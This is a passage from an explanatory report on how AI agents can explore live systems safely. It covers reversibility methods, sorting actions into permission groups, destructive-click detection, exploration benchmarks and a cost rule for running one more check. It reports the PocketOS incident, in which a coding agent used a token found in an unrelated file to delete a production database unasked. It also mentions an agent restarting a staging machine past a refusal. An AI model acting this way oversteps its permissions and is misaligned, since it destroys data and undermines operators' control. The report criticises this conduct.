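Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal (2025), in *Learning to Undo*, point out that such an estimate only warns the agent and can't repair anything. They combined a simpler estimate with a rollback operator, which puts the agent back in its previous state. Each time the agent takes action a in state s, the program gives it K steps to return to s. It records y = 1 if the agent returns in time and y = 0 if it doesn't, then updates a running average with a small learning rate α:

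Φ(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Φ(s, a) + α · y

A low Φ reduces the reward for the action. If the result is much worse than the agent expected, the program also cancels the move. In CliffWalking, a game where the agent crosses a grid beside a cliff, this method reduced falls by more than 99.8 per cent and raised the average score by 55 per cent. In Taxi, where the agent picks up and delivers passengers, it cut illegal actions by at least 99.9 per cent and raised the total reward by 65.7 per cent.

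Sorstkins and colleagues then removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered, and found that most of the improvement came from the rollback. In these games, the program can return the agent to its previous square after any move, so the agent hardly needs to identify irreversible moves, because practically none exist. The result is less useful for the web shop than it looks, because actions such as sending an email can't be rolled back.

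Shaik and Venkataraman tested Leave No Trace, Learning to Undo and several other methods on courses containing a trap whose pull was stronger than the robot's motor. Every method that trained without outside resets got permanently stuck more often as the trap got larger. When they weakened the pull enough for the robot to escape and changed nothing else, these methods never got stuck.

They also built a shield that overrides an action when the estimated chance of returning afterwards is too low. With a small trap, it reduced the share of runs that ended stuck from 63 per cent to zero, but with a large one the share fell only from 89 per cent to 88. When the shield was given perfect information about which states were recoverable, the robot never got stuck, though with the largest traps it never finished the task either. Actions need to be checked before they start. In a separate test, a robot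 arm's detector predicted almost perfectly when a cube would fall off a table, but by then the cube was already sliding and the arm couldn't get in front of it.

### Reversible, authorized and harmless

Even a perfect test of reversibility would not show whether an action is authorized or harmless, which the operator also needs to know. An action is reversible if someone can restore the earlier state, authorized if someone with the right to decide has allowed it, and harmless if nobody is worse off because of it. An action can have any combination of these properties, though they usually go together and people often treat them as one.

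Reversibility alone doesn't determine whether an agent may try an action. Restarting the staging machine was reversible in the narrow sense that the machine came back, but it also bypassed a refusal and ruined a colleague's test. If the agent switched off payments in the public shop for ten minutes, it could restore the setting with one command but not recover the lost sales. An email that the developer asked the agent to send can't be unsent, but it is authorized and perhaps welcome. Adding a line to a log is also permanent, and people don't object to it.

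Reading is the hardest case for the methods above. Suppose the agent opens the table of customers' names and addresses to see whether an odd character in someone's name is causing the errors. A reset policy would allow this, since the database is unchanged and the agent has nothing to restore. Relative reachability would give a penalty of zero, since every state of the server is as reachable as before. But the customers' details are now in the agent's context, which may be sent to another company's computers and saved in a transcript, and the agent can't undo this by closing the table.

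A read-only account protects a database well against damage but does not stop the agent from disclosing the data, so the operator has to decide separately what the agent may see.

### Sorting actions before the run

The operator can turn all this into a list that puts actions into four groups: free to try, try only on a copy, try after a check, and never try unasked. These questions, taken in order, settle most cases:

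1. Has someone with the right to decide allowed this kind of action, on this system? If not, or if the system has already refused it, the agent doesn't try it unasked.
2. Could it do lasting harm that no check beforehand would rule out? If so, the agent again doesn't try it unasked.
3. Does it leave everything that other people use as it was? If so, the agent is free to try it.
4. Would a copy of the system answer the same question? If so, the agent uses the copy. If not, it first checks whatever would make the action safe.

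For the failing orders, the list might look like this.

| Action | Group | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read the last 200 lines of the order log | Free to try | The developer gave access, and this log contains no customer details |
| Count the orders by status | Free to try | One quick query that returns only totals |
| Delete the failed orders to see whether new ones go through | Only on a copy | The testers may need those orders, and a copied database gives the same answer |
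| Send 2,000 orders at once to see whether the connections run out | Only on a copy | It could stop the staging shop for everyone |
| Send one test order | After a check | The payment provider must be in test mode, and the address must not belong to a customer |
| Change the payment timeout | After a check | The agent must have saved the old file, and no running test may depend on it |
| Restart the whole machine through the hosting API | Never unasked | Other people work on it, and the agent's account may not restart even the order program |
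| Export the customer table | Never unasked | Nobody can take back a disclosure |

The test order and the timeout aren't in the copy group because the fault may be in this server's own connection to the payment provider, and a copy might not have that fault. The two checks are quick, and the first would have prevented the stray order confirmation.

A copy is safe only if the operator has cut its connections to outside systems. Cloning a server copies only its local state, so a clone that still holds a working key for the payment provider can charge a real card.

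The entries must name an action's target and details as well as its command. An operator who marked `cat` as free to try would also let the agent write to files through shell redirection. An `UPDATE` statement is also much riskier in the public shop than on staging.

No operator will think of every action, so the list also needs a default for unlisted ones. "After a check" is a reasonable default for a staging system, and "never unasked" for anything that touches customers or money. An action's group can also change during the run. For example, overwriting the settings file goes from minor to serious once the agent has deleted the saved copy.

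The list shouldn't depend entirely on the model obeying it. If the agent's hosting token doesn't permit restarts, the agent can't restart the machine, however promising a restart looks. This approach takes some of the operator's time and makes the agent less useful, since an agent with a long "never unasked" list mostly waits for replies.

### Detecting destructive clicks

On an unfamiliar website, nobody has marked in advance which buttons an agent may try. Koh, McAleer and colleagues (2024) faced this problem in *Tree Search for Language Model Agents*, when they let web agents explore several paths to a goal. Their agent tries several actions, scores the pages they lead to and continues from the most promising one. To return to an earlier page, the program resets the website and repeats the steps that led there. This search method raised the success rate of a GPT-4o agent from 15.0 to 19.2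 per cent on WebArena, a set of 812 tasks on working replicas of a shop, a forum and other sites.

An agent that clicks the order button in a real shop to see what happens places a real order, and nobody can reset the shop afterwards. Koh and colleagues call an action destructive if it irreversibly changes the state of a website and is hard to backtrack from. For real-world use, they suggested a classifier that predicts such actions, hand-written rules that put certain pages off limits, or a model that simulates the result of a click.

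*WebOperator* (Dihan, Hashem and colleagues, 2025) describes a search that checks for destructive actions twice. The check before execution uses only what is on the page. It treats scrolling, links and most other elements as safe, and flags button clicks and pressing Enter in a text field. It makes exceptions for buttons with labels such as "back", "search" or "refresh", for buttons that open a menu, and for visitors who haven't logged in.

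While an action runs, WebOperator watches the requests the browser sends. A GET request normally just fetches data. POST, PUT, PATCH and DELETE requests usually send or change something, so WebOperator treats them as confirmation that the action was destructive.

After a confirmed destructive action, the pages visited earlier may no longer match the site, so WebOperator marks them all as invalid, empties its queue of waiting actions and continues the search from the current page. It also tries to delay destructive actions. It generally takes safe actions first, and when the queue is crowded it keeps only the most promising destructive action. After a set number of destructive actions, it prioritizes finishing if it has an answer.

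WebOperator delays a destructive click but then makes it without asking anyone for permission, so the method does more to keep the search consistent than to protect the website.

With GPT-4o and a limit of 20 steps, WebOperator solved 54.6 per cent of the WebArena tasks. With a limit of 10 steps it solved 42.7 per cent, compared with 37.2 per cent for the best earlier tree search in the comparison. It had to backtrack at least once in about 40 per cent of the tasks it solved.

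It is less clear how much of this came from recognizing destructive actions. On a subset of 155 tasks, a plain tree search solved 51.6 per cent. Adding special handling for destructive actions, along with saved pages to return to, did not change that figure. A better rule for choosing the next action raised it to 58.7 per cent. Part of that rule is to postpone destructive actions, so detecting them may have helped indirectly. Testing the way back in a second browser tab raised the figure to 60.0 per cent. These figures measure only task completion, and an agent can complete a task while leaving damage behind.

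The first check raises many false alarms. The second confirmed only about 37 per cent of the actions that the first had flagged. Dihan and colleagues accept this in exchange for a quick test. A false alarm matters little when the agent only postpones flagged actions, but it would be more disruptive in a system that stopped to ask a person each time.

Changes that the checks miss are more worrying, and the 37 per cent figure doesn't count them. Some websites log users out or cancel a subscription when they follow an ordinary link. The first check treats links as safe, and if the browser sends a GET request, the second check passes the action too. A visitor can also submit a contact form without logging in. Only the second check would detect this, and only after the message had been sent. The second check can also flag harmless actions, because some sites use POST for searches that change nothing.

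Dihan and colleagues regard the second tab as a backup for such cases. In that tab, the agent repeats its earlier steps and gives up if the page doesn't look as expected. This protects the page in the original tab, but both tabs use the same server. If a destructive step has passed both checks, repeating it could make the change twice.

The same two checks would work fairly well on the web shop's hosting API, where the restart was a POST request, but they would also allow a GET request for the full list of customers.

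### How often deployed agents do something irreversible

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates how often deployed agents take irreversible actions and how often they have safeguards. The company randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from its public API, through which customers run their own agents on its Claude models. Claude then read each call in context and judged how risky the action was, how independently the agent was working and what safeguards it had. Only 0.8 per cent of the actions appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. About 80 per cent of the calls came from agents that seemed to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval.

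Claude made these judgments, and privacy rules kept Anthropic's staff from inspecting the underlying data by hand. The staff checked the classifications against internal data where they could and found that Claude often overestimated human involvement. Claude also couldn't tell real actions from tests, and some of the riskiest calls were probably security evaluations with nothing at stake. The sample covers one provider in late 2025 and early 2026, and almost half of the calls were for software engineering, where people can usually undo a bad edit.

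The 0.8 per cent figure matters because it amounts to about 8,000 irreversible actions in this sample alone. It is not an accident rate, since most of those emails were presumably supposed to go out. If irreversible actions were spread evenly and independently across calls, an agent that made 100 calls would have a 55 per cent chance of taking at least one. In reality they must cluster, so an agent that answers customers takes many and one that edits code on a laptop may take none. Operators therefore need the figure for their own agent, because the average across all of Anthropic's customers is a poor guide to it.

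Anthropic also judged each call separately because it couldn't link calls to its API into sessions. This approach misses damage done over several steps. For example, if an agent deletes a backup and then the original, each deletion may look recoverable to anyone who assumes the other copy still exists.

The risk scores in the same study support treating reversibility and harm separately. On a scale from 1 to 10, Claude gave an average of 4.4 to a group of calls that retrieved and displayed patients' medical records and 3.6 to a group that deployed fixes to live web applications, even though only the deployments change the system they act on.

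Users' habits are another reason to sort actions in advance. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, new users let the agent run without asking them to approve each action in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, and users with about 750 sessions do so in more than 40 per cent. The experienced users interrupt more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic takes this as a sign that they are still supervising, and argues against rules requiring a person to approve every action. That seems right for a long file edit, which a watchful user can stop halfway and reverse. But a request to delete a server may take less than a second, so a user who relies on interrupting will usually see it too late.

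## Finding out enough before acting

A list of permitted actions doesn't help an agent that is wrong about the system. The longer payment timeout was easy to reverse but still a bad repair, because the web shop's agent had only guessed that the payment provider was slow. The agent was free to look up the times of the three paid orders at any point, but it never did. It would have found that all three went through before eleven the previous evening and that every order since had failed, which points to a change overnight rather than a slow provider.

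Researchers have tested whether language models tend to stop looking too early, mostly with small artificial problems for which a good strategy is known.

### Stopping too early

The standard problem is the multi-armed bandit, named after slot machines. A player faces several buttons, each of which gives a reward with a fixed probability that the player doesn't know. Pressing a button gives information only about that button. In the main test in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024), one of five buttons gave a reward 60 per cent of the time and the other four did so 40 per cent of the time. The model had 100 presses, and its context held the results so far.

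A greedy player presses every button once, then always chooses the button with the highest average reward so far. If the best button gives no reward on its first press and another button does, the greedy player may never press the best one again. In 48 per cent of 1,000 simulated runs, the greedy player never pressed the best button during the second half of the run. Thompson sampling and UCB, two standard algorithms that account for uncertainty about rarely pressed buttons, neglected the best button in this way in 1 and 2 per cent of runs respectively.

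GPT-4 with the plainest prompt behaved much like the greedy player. In five of ten runs, it never pressed the best button in the second half. Only one of the ten prompt designs tested on GPT-4 here worked. That prompt hinted that the model should explore, gave the number of presses and the average result for each button instead of the raw list of results, and asked for step-by-step reasoning. With two other designs, the model avoided the greedy failure but pressed all the buttons about equally to the end, so it collected information without using it.

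The problem was not visible in total reward. Over 100 presses, GPT-4 with the plainest prompt had a higher median reward than either standard algorithm because in some runs it happened to settle on the best button early. A few short test sessions can mislead an operator in the same way, since an agent that guesses looks quick and competent until a guess is wrong.

Those models date from 2023, and the result is now mostly of historical interest. But JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Explore*, found the same habit in several newer models, including GPT-5. They gave each model a fixed number of queries and scored the best answer it found as a share of the highest possible score. There were three tasks:

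- Find the highest point of a hidden curve that has seven low hills and one tall, narrow peak.
- Find the most valuable node in a tree where some branches start well and then stop improving, while others start badly and end much higher.
- Set 15 true-or-false switches to satisfy as many hidden conditions as possible, when 80 of the 120 conditions are copies of a single one that depends on four of the switches.

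Each task has a program of a few lines for comparison. The program for the hidden curve makes 80 per cent of its queries at points spread across the whole range and the rest near the best point found so far.

| Task | GPT-5, one run of 48 queries | GPT-5, best of four runs of 12 | Simple program, 48 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden curve | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.97 |
| Tree | 0.63 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Switches | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.84 |

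JafariRaviz and colleagues examined failed runs by a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. On the curve, it tried a few scattered points and then used its remaining queries around a low hill. In the tree, it followed a bad branch all the way down. Larger budgets helped the two models they tested this on much less than they helped the simple programs.

GPT-5 ran at minimal reasoning effort, so the table probably understates what it could do. But more reasoning doesn't reliably improve scores. GPT-5 mini scored lower on all three tasks at medium effort than at minimal effort, with 48 queries in each case.

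The middle column of the table shows that splitting 48 queries into four separate runs of 12 helped most of the models on most of the tasks, even though a single run of 48 could ask exactly the same questions. This is probably because a model starting a fresh run isn't committed to its guess from an earlier one. Whether splitting helps also depends on how often the full budget succeeds. Suppose a full budget succeeds 20 per cent of the time, and half a budget succeeds about 14 per cent of the time because later queries add little. Two half-budget runs then have a 26 per cent chance that at least one succeeds. If the full budget succeeds 90 per cent of the time and later queries add equally little, splitting it in two lowers the chance to about 87 per cent.

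Fresh starts work here because a query changes nothing, but four agents working separately on the staging server would interfere with each other. A safer option is to let several agents read the same logs and propose causes, but let only one make changes.

JafariRaviz and colleagues also tried replacing the history with a summary at regular intervals. For the hidden curve, the summary listed the queried points in order and the gaps between them. With six summaries, Qwen2.5-7B's score on that task rose from 0.33 to 0.62, although the summaries contained no new facts. This agrees with the bandit result, where the only successful prompt also had a summary. A harness could similarly keep a list of what the web shop's agent hasn't looked at, such as recent changes to the settings files.

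### What a game score can show

Newer models are far better at working out unfamiliar environments. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by playing. Humans can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.37 per cent. An April revision of the foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3*, put the best score at 0.50 per cent. By July, Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.16 per cent.

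On September 3, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's Standard harness, which is the same for every provider. It scored 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter harness, which uses OpenAI's own features for managing context. The foundation published both figures in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) and considers the lower one the fair comparison between models. The model was the same in both cases, so the 37-point difference came from the software around it.

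These scores are good evidence that language models can explore, but little evidence that they will explore carefully in a live system. Pressing an unknown button to see what it does works well in a game that can be restarted, but it is dangerous in a hosting account, where the effect may be permanent. The scores also come from tests where finding things out is the whole task, whereas an agent with a repair to finish may act on a guess without investigating first.

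### The PocketOS deletion

In the bandit problem, a player that stops exploring too early loses some reward, but a deployed agent that acts on too little information can destroy real data. On April 24, 2026, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, an agent apparently acting on a guess deleted the working database of PocketOS, which makes software that car rental firms use for bookings and payments. The company's founder, Jer Crane, described the accident the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

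According to Crane, the agent, which ran Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in the coding tool Cursor, was doing a routine job in the company's staging environment. It came across a credential mismatch and set out to fix it by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at the hosting company Railway. It needed an API token for this and found one in a file unrelated to the job. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains and didn't know that it could also delete storage.

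The agent then sent a single request to delete the volume, and Railway's API carried it out in nine seconds without requiring confirmation. The volume held the live database, and its backups disappeared with it. Crane believed they were lost, and he quotes the line "wiping a volume deletes all backups" from Railway's documentation. The newest copy he could restore was three months old, so on Saturday morning rental firms had customers at the counter and no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping them rebuild the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

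Railway confirmed the central facts in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, where Mahmoud Abdelwahab writes that the agent found a token on the user's machine and used it to delete a production volume. Users could undo deletions made through the dashboard for 48 hours, but deletions through the part of the API the agent used took effect immediately. Railway has since added the same 48-hour delay to the API.

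The two companies disagree about whether the token's access could have been narrower. Crane says every Railway token has full authority. Abdelwahab says Railway offers narrower tokens and that this one had the widest access available, though he concedes that the process for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious.

The data also survived. Abdelwahab says that the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable, that Railway keeps separate disaster backups elsewhere, and that the customer got everything back. According to 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (2026), Railway's chief executive confirmed the recovery to ABC News, and Crane confirmed it in a later post. Some reports, including Jacobs's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* (2026), still describe a permanent loss. They follow Crane's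 first post, which he wrote before the recovery.

The agent's reasons are much less certain. When Crane asked for an explanation, the model wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and that it hadn't checked whether other environments used the same volume or read Railway's documentation. Newspapers called this a confession. A model asked to explain an earlier action writes a plausible account from the text in its context, which in this case included an angry question, and the account need not match whatever produced the action. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* also advised readers to be careful with details that came from the chatbot. A full log of the session would make some of the claims easy to check, because it would show whether the agent had opened the documentation or looked up the volume before it sent the request.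 Railway could see the request arrive, but the earlier steps took place in Crane's own tools.

If the model's account is roughly right, a minute of reading would probably have prevented the accident. The warning about backups was in the documentation, and the volume's details might have shown which environment used it. The agent searched through files for a way to carry out the deletion until it found a working token, but it apparently didn't check what the deletion would affect.

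Even if the agent had confirmed that the volume belonged only to staging, it should still have asked before deleting it. Nobody had requested the deletion, and Crane had supplied the token for a different purpose.

### From reading to the smallest real change

A careful agent learns as much as it can from steps that change nothing before it makes a change. In the web shop, the orders still fail after thirty seconds, and the agent needs a better explanation than the provider being slow.

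The agent begins by running read-only checks. A query shows that the last paid order was at 22:51 the previous evening. The command `ls -lt /etc/shop` lists the settings files, most recently changed first. The file in which the agent edited the timeout is at the top, followed by `payment.env`, which somebody changed at 23:04. `payment.env` contains the address the shop sends its payments to.

The agent should next read the documentation. The payment provider's manual gives a different address for test payments from the one in the file, so a wrong address is the most likely cause, though the manual could be out of date. The agent should also read what the order program does when it restarts, such as whether it resends all the failed orders.

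Some tools, such as the file-copying program `rsync`, offer a dry run that lists what they would do without doing it. For a database, the agent can run a `SELECT` with the same condition as the `DELETE` it plans, to see which rows the deletion would remove. Abdelwahab describes a similar feature at Railway that collects changes and displays them for review before they take effect. The feature didn't protect PocketOS, because the agent sent its request straight to an older part of the API.

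A dry run covers only the effects that the tool is programmed to check. Deleting the rows inside a transaction and then rolling back is a more realistic test, but it can make other people's queries wait while the transaction is open.

If a copy of the system is available, the agent can use it to confirm that the order program starts with the corrected file. The copy has no connection to the payment provider, so it can't show whether payments will work.

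An agent should write down what it expects to happen before it acts on the real system. *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) presents WebDreamer, a web agent built around this step. For each click the agent might make, a language model describes the page that would probably follow. The model then scores these imagined pages, and the agent makes the click with the best score. The agent can thus compare several actions without carrying them all out, which is useful on a site where purchases are final.

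A prediction can't catch every mistake, because it may rest on the same false belief as the plan. An agent that believes a volume belongs only to staging will predict that deleting it affects only staging. The prediction still helps after the agent acts, because a surprising result is easier to notice when the expected one is in the context. For the web shop, the agent writes that one test order will go through within two seconds if the address is the cause.

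Last, the agent tests its prediction with the smallest real change that can do so. It can set the new address for a single test order, in the provider's test mode and without a customer's email address, rather than edit `payment.env`, which affects everyone's orders. If the order goes through, the agent has good evidence for the cause and has changed almost nothing in the shop. It can then put the timeout back to two seconds and ask the developer to correct the file and restart the order program, since its own account isn't allowed to restart it.

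### Exploring before the task

An agent could also explore before it receives a task at all. Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, placed agents in three text-based worlds (a household, a science laboratory and a crafting game) and told them to learn as much as possible in up to 100 steps. They had prepared a list of checkpoints for each world, such as rooms, important objects and things the agent could do with them. An agent's coverage is the share of checkpoints it found:

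coverage = checkpoints found / all checkpoints

The agent then summarized what it had learned, and a small model, Qwen3-4B, attempted tasks with that summary in its context. The same model always did the tasks, so any difference in results came from the quality of the exploration.

| Explorer | Average coverage | Change in task success, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89.5 per cent | +8.6 |
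| GPT-4.1 | 49.3 per cent | +2.0 |
| LLaMA3.1-8B | 30.9 per cent | −1.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 28.5 per cent | −2.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on tasks | 18.8 per cent | −0.8 |

The weaker explorers made the results slightly worse. The second model relied on their notes even though notes from shallow exploration are incomplete and sometimes misleading. In the household world, notes from only ten steps of exploration lowered the success rate, whichever of two trained explorers wrote them.

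The last row of the table concerns how training affects exploration. Reinforcement learning that rewards only finished tasks gives an agent no reason to explore for its own sake. After such training, coverage fell from 28.5 to 18.8 per cent for Qwen3-4B and from 22.2 to 12.6 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B.

Ye and colleagues then mixed in one exploration run for every five task runs during training, and rewarded the exploration runs for coverage. With this training, Qwen3-4B solved 77.2 per cent of tasks when it started on them directly and 79.5 per cent when it explored first. When trained on task runs alone, it solved 73.9 and 73.5 per cent respectively. In failed runs, the mixed training cut the share of repeated actions from 63.4 to 24.9 per cent and raised the rate of recovery from errors from zero to 20.1 per cent.

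Live systems don't come with a list of checkpoints, and coverage is a poor goal when there are parts of a system an agent shouldn't access. An agent rewarded for seeing everything in the web shop would soon open the customer table. An operator could instead write a short list of things to check, covering which environment the credentials give access to, who else uses the machine, when the last backup ran and what changed in the past day. Checking them takes an agent a few minutes and addresses the kind of ignorance that seems to have caused the PocketOS deletion.

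The accident at PocketOS also makes the high score of Claude Opus 4.5 less reassuring, because the agent there ran on the next version of the same model. One accident proves little about a model, but Ye and colleagues measured what agents find when told to explore, and nobody had told the PocketOS agent to explore.

### When to stop looking

Checking takes time, so an agent can't check everything before it acts. In *Calibrate-Then-Act*, Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026) studied how an agent should decide whether to check further or act. Their simplest problem is a version of Pandora's Box. One of several boxes contains a prize, and the agent knows how likely each box is to hold it. The agent can claim a box without looking inside, or it can first look inside one, which multiplies the value of the prize by a factor γ below 1.

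With two boxes, a single look always reveals where the prize is, so looking first is worth γ for certain. Claiming the more likely box without looking is worth p on average, where p is the probability that the prize is in that box. The agent should therefore claim without looking when p > γ. If looking once reduces the prize by a fifth, γ is 0.8, so an agent should claim immediately if it is 90 per cent sure but look first if it is 70 per cent sure.

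With three boxes, the small model Qwen3-8B followed the reference policy in 94 per cent of cases when it had the probabilities and could reason before answering. This fell to 23 per cent without the probabilities, which the policy needs, and to 20 per cent when the model had the probabilities but couldn't reason.

Outside such puzzles, nobody hands the agent the probabilities. Ding and colleagues therefore estimated them separately and put the estimates in the prompt. In one test, the model could answer a factual question from memory or first search for a relevant text at a cost. It should search when

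γ · p_search ≥ p_memory,

where the two probabilities are its chances of answering correctly after a search and from memory. To estimate p_memory, they asked the model how confident it was and corrected its answer using its record on other questions.

The correction reduced calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, from 0.618 to 0.029. The model answered only 22.6 per cent of the test questions correctly from memory, so the original gap suggests that it typically claimed to be more than 80 per cent sure. The effect on its choices was modest. On 1,000 questions, the average reward after deductions for searching rose from 0.283 to 0.293, compared with 0.213 for always searching and 0.226 for never searching.

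In another test, the agent had to read a data file without knowing its format. It could run a small check on one feature of the format, such as which character separates the columns, or run its full program to see whether it worked. A small separate model learned to estimate the probabilities of different formats from the file's name. It guessed about 67 per cent of the features correctly, which was close to the best possible because the link between names and formats was partly random.

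Agents trained by ordinary reinforcement learning always ran a check first, even when the penalty for checking was high compared with the penalty for trying the program. Agents trained with the probabilities in the prompt adjusted to the penalties and earned an average reward of 0.268, compared with 0.259 for the ordinary agents. They were slightly less accurate, at 99.1 per cent compared with 99.7, because they sometimes skipped a check that would have helped.

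That exchange makes sense when a wrong answer just earns nothing, as in these tests. An agent's mistake in a live system can do serious damage, so the calculation has to include the size of the possible loss.

### The rule for one more check

Suppose an agent has a guess about the system and is ready to act on it. Let q be the chance that the guess is right, L the loss from acting on a wrong guess, c the loss from running one more check, and d the chance that the check reveals an error if there is one. Assume for now that an agent that discovers its error avoids all of L.

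If the agent acts at once, its expected loss is (1 − q) × L. If it checks first, it pays c, and it suffers the loss only when the guess is wrong and the check misses this, so the expected total is c + (1 − q) × (1 − d) × L. Checking is better when

(1 − q) × d × L > c.

Suppose an agent is 98 per cent sure its guess is right, and a one-minute check would catch nine in ten wrong guesses. If a wrong guess would cause an outage of 1,800 minutes, the check saves 0.02 × 0.9 × 1,800 = 32.4 minutes on average, so the agent should run it. If a wrong guess would take only five minutes to repair, the check saves 0.02 × 0.9 × 5 = 0.09 minutes on average, which is less than the minute it takes. The check breaks even when a wrong guess would lose about 56 minutes.

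Crane had been waiting about 30 hours, or 1,800 minutes, when he published his post. If a mistake could cause an outage that long, the agent would have to be more than 99.94 per cent sure it was right before it could reasonably skip a one-minute check. General knowledge about hosting companies could not justify that much confidence about one particular volume.

The same rule settles how many checks to make. If the check finds nothing wrong, and it never raises false alarms, the chance that the guess is right becomes

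q′ = q / (q + (1 − q) × (1 − d)).

In the example, q rises from 98 to about 99.8 per cent. A second check of the same quality would save 3.3 minutes on average, so it is still worthwhile. A third would save only 0.33 minutes, so the agent should stop and act. These savings depend on each check being able to catch errors that the earlier ones missed. Running the same query twice adds almost nothing, because d is close to zero the second time.

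If the check can raise a false alarm, the expected delay from false alarms belongs on the right-hand side of the rule. Suppose a check wrongly reports a problem 5 per cent of the time and each false alarm causes a 20-minute delay while a person looks into it. This adds 0.98 × 0.05 × 20, or about one minute, to that side. The agent should still check before risking the long outage.

Everything has to be in the same unit, and some losses don't convert well into minutes. L should include what other people lose, such as the colleague's half-finished test on the staging machine. Similarly, c should include any harm the check itself does, so reading the customer table can count for more than a minute even if the query takes only a minute. The rule applies only to actions the agent is allowed to take.

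### When the agent is too sure

The least reliable number in the rule is q, because it usually comes from the same model that made the guess. Suppose the agent's stated confidence is 98 per cent, but guesses of this kind are right only 80 per cent of the time. The chance of error is then 20 per cent rather than 2 per cent, so the check is worth ten times as much as the stated confidence implies.

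| Loss if the guess is wrong | Value of the check at q = 0.98 | Value of the check at q = 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 0.09 minutes | 0.9 minutes |
| 30 minutes | 0.54 minutes | 5.4 minutes |
| 1,800 minutes | 32.4 minutes | 324 minutes |

If the check takes one minute, the mistake changes the decision only in the middle row, where the agent skips a check it should have made. In the bottom row, the loss is large enough that the agent checks anyway.

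An extremely confident agent loses that protection. At q = 0.9999, the check before an 1,800-minute outage seems to save only 0.16 minutes, so the agent skips it. If the true probability is 0.98, skipping the check loses about 31 minutes on average. Most skips lose nothing and only a few lead to the outage, so an operator watching the agent would see a long run of quick successes.

The obvious remedy is to correct the model's stated confidence against its record, as Ding and colleagues did. This works well for questions with thousands of known answers, but less well for rare and serious mistakes. An agent with a 3 per cent error rate would still get all of 100 similar guesses right about one time in twenty. A hundred successes therefore can't support a stated confidence of 99.94 per cent, and few companies have records of thousands of comparable deletions.

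A cruder method is to cap q. If the harness treats every guess as at most 95 per cent certain, however high the model's stated confidence, then the agent runs a one-minute check that catches nine errors in ten before any action that could waste more than about 22 minutes. Many of these checks will find nothing.

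## Reading an error and deciding whether to retry

The web shop's agent now suspects the shop sends its payments to the wrong address, so it sends one test order using the address in the provider's manual. If that order fails too, the right next step depends on the kind of failure. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) sorts failed tool calls into four kinds, and the test order could produce any of them.

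| Message | Kind | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| `503 Service Unavailable` | Transient: the fault should pass by itself | Wait a little and repeat the same call |
| `400 Bad Request: "currency" must not be empty` | Fixable: the call needs different arguments | Add the currency and call again |
| `403 Forbidden: this key may not create payments` | Unrecoverable: the agent has no means of fixing it | Stop and tell the developer |
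| `curl: (52) Empty reply from server` | Ambiguous: the message fits several causes | Find out more, starting with the order log |

Responding wrongly to an error can mislead the agent as well as waste a call. If the agent reacted to the 503 by changing the currency and the next order went through, it would conclude that the change had fixed the problem, when the fault had been temporary. The earlier "Access denied" was an unrecoverable error, so the agent should have stopped there.

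The kind of error also depends on what the call does. If the connection times out while the agent is reading a log, the agent can read it again. But if the agent was creating an order, it can't tell from the same timeout message whether the order was created.

Some failures produce no error message. The payment provider might accept the test order but record 50 cents instead of 50 euros. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) tested six models over 1,920 trials. Agents treated a failure as a problem in 91.3 per cent of trials when the tool reported an error, but in only 58.8 per cent when it returned a wrong value in the normal format. They also reported problems that didn't exist in 26.8 per cent of trials, so some of those detections may have been luck. Prompting agents to check after each call didn't close the gap. The web shop's agent had predicted only that the order would go through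 within two seconds, which wouldn't expose a wrong amount.

### Where the model reads the error

A harness normally returns an error in a tool message, the part of the conversation reserved for tool results. Woo and colleagues tested 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters to see whether the same error has a different effect when it appears elsewhere in the conversation.

In their first experiment, the researchers had each model look up something like a flight or a parcel, and the lookup failed. They either left the error in the tool message or deleted the failed call and restated the error in a note at the end of the user's request. They also tried both versions with a sentence of guidance, such as "Retrying the same call is expected to succeed." The table shows how often two of the models responded correctly, with each figure based on 60 conversations.

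| Delivery of the error | Qwen3-8B repeats after a transient error | Qwen3-8B stops after an unrecoverable error | Llama-3.1-8B repeats after a transient error | Llama-3.1-8B stops after an unrecoverable error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool message | 0 per cent | 100 per cent | 98 per cent | 2 per cent |
| Tool message with guidance | 8 per cent | 100 per cent | 98 per cent | 10 per cent |
| Note | 100 per cent | 60 per cent | 100 per cent | 0 per cent |
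| Note with guidance | 100 per cent | 100 per cent | 100 per cent | 0 per cent |

With the ordinary tool message, Qwen3-8B gave up after nearly every error and Llama-3.1-8B almost never did, so neither distinguished between the two kinds of error. Four of the other models in the main experiment behaved like Qwen3-8B, repeating the call after at most 37 per cent of transient errors.

Stronger wording didn't get Llama-3.1-8B to stop calling tools. It stopped in none of 60 conversations with the instruction "Do not call any tool again", but in 59 of 60 when the failed call stayed in the context and a new user message followed it.

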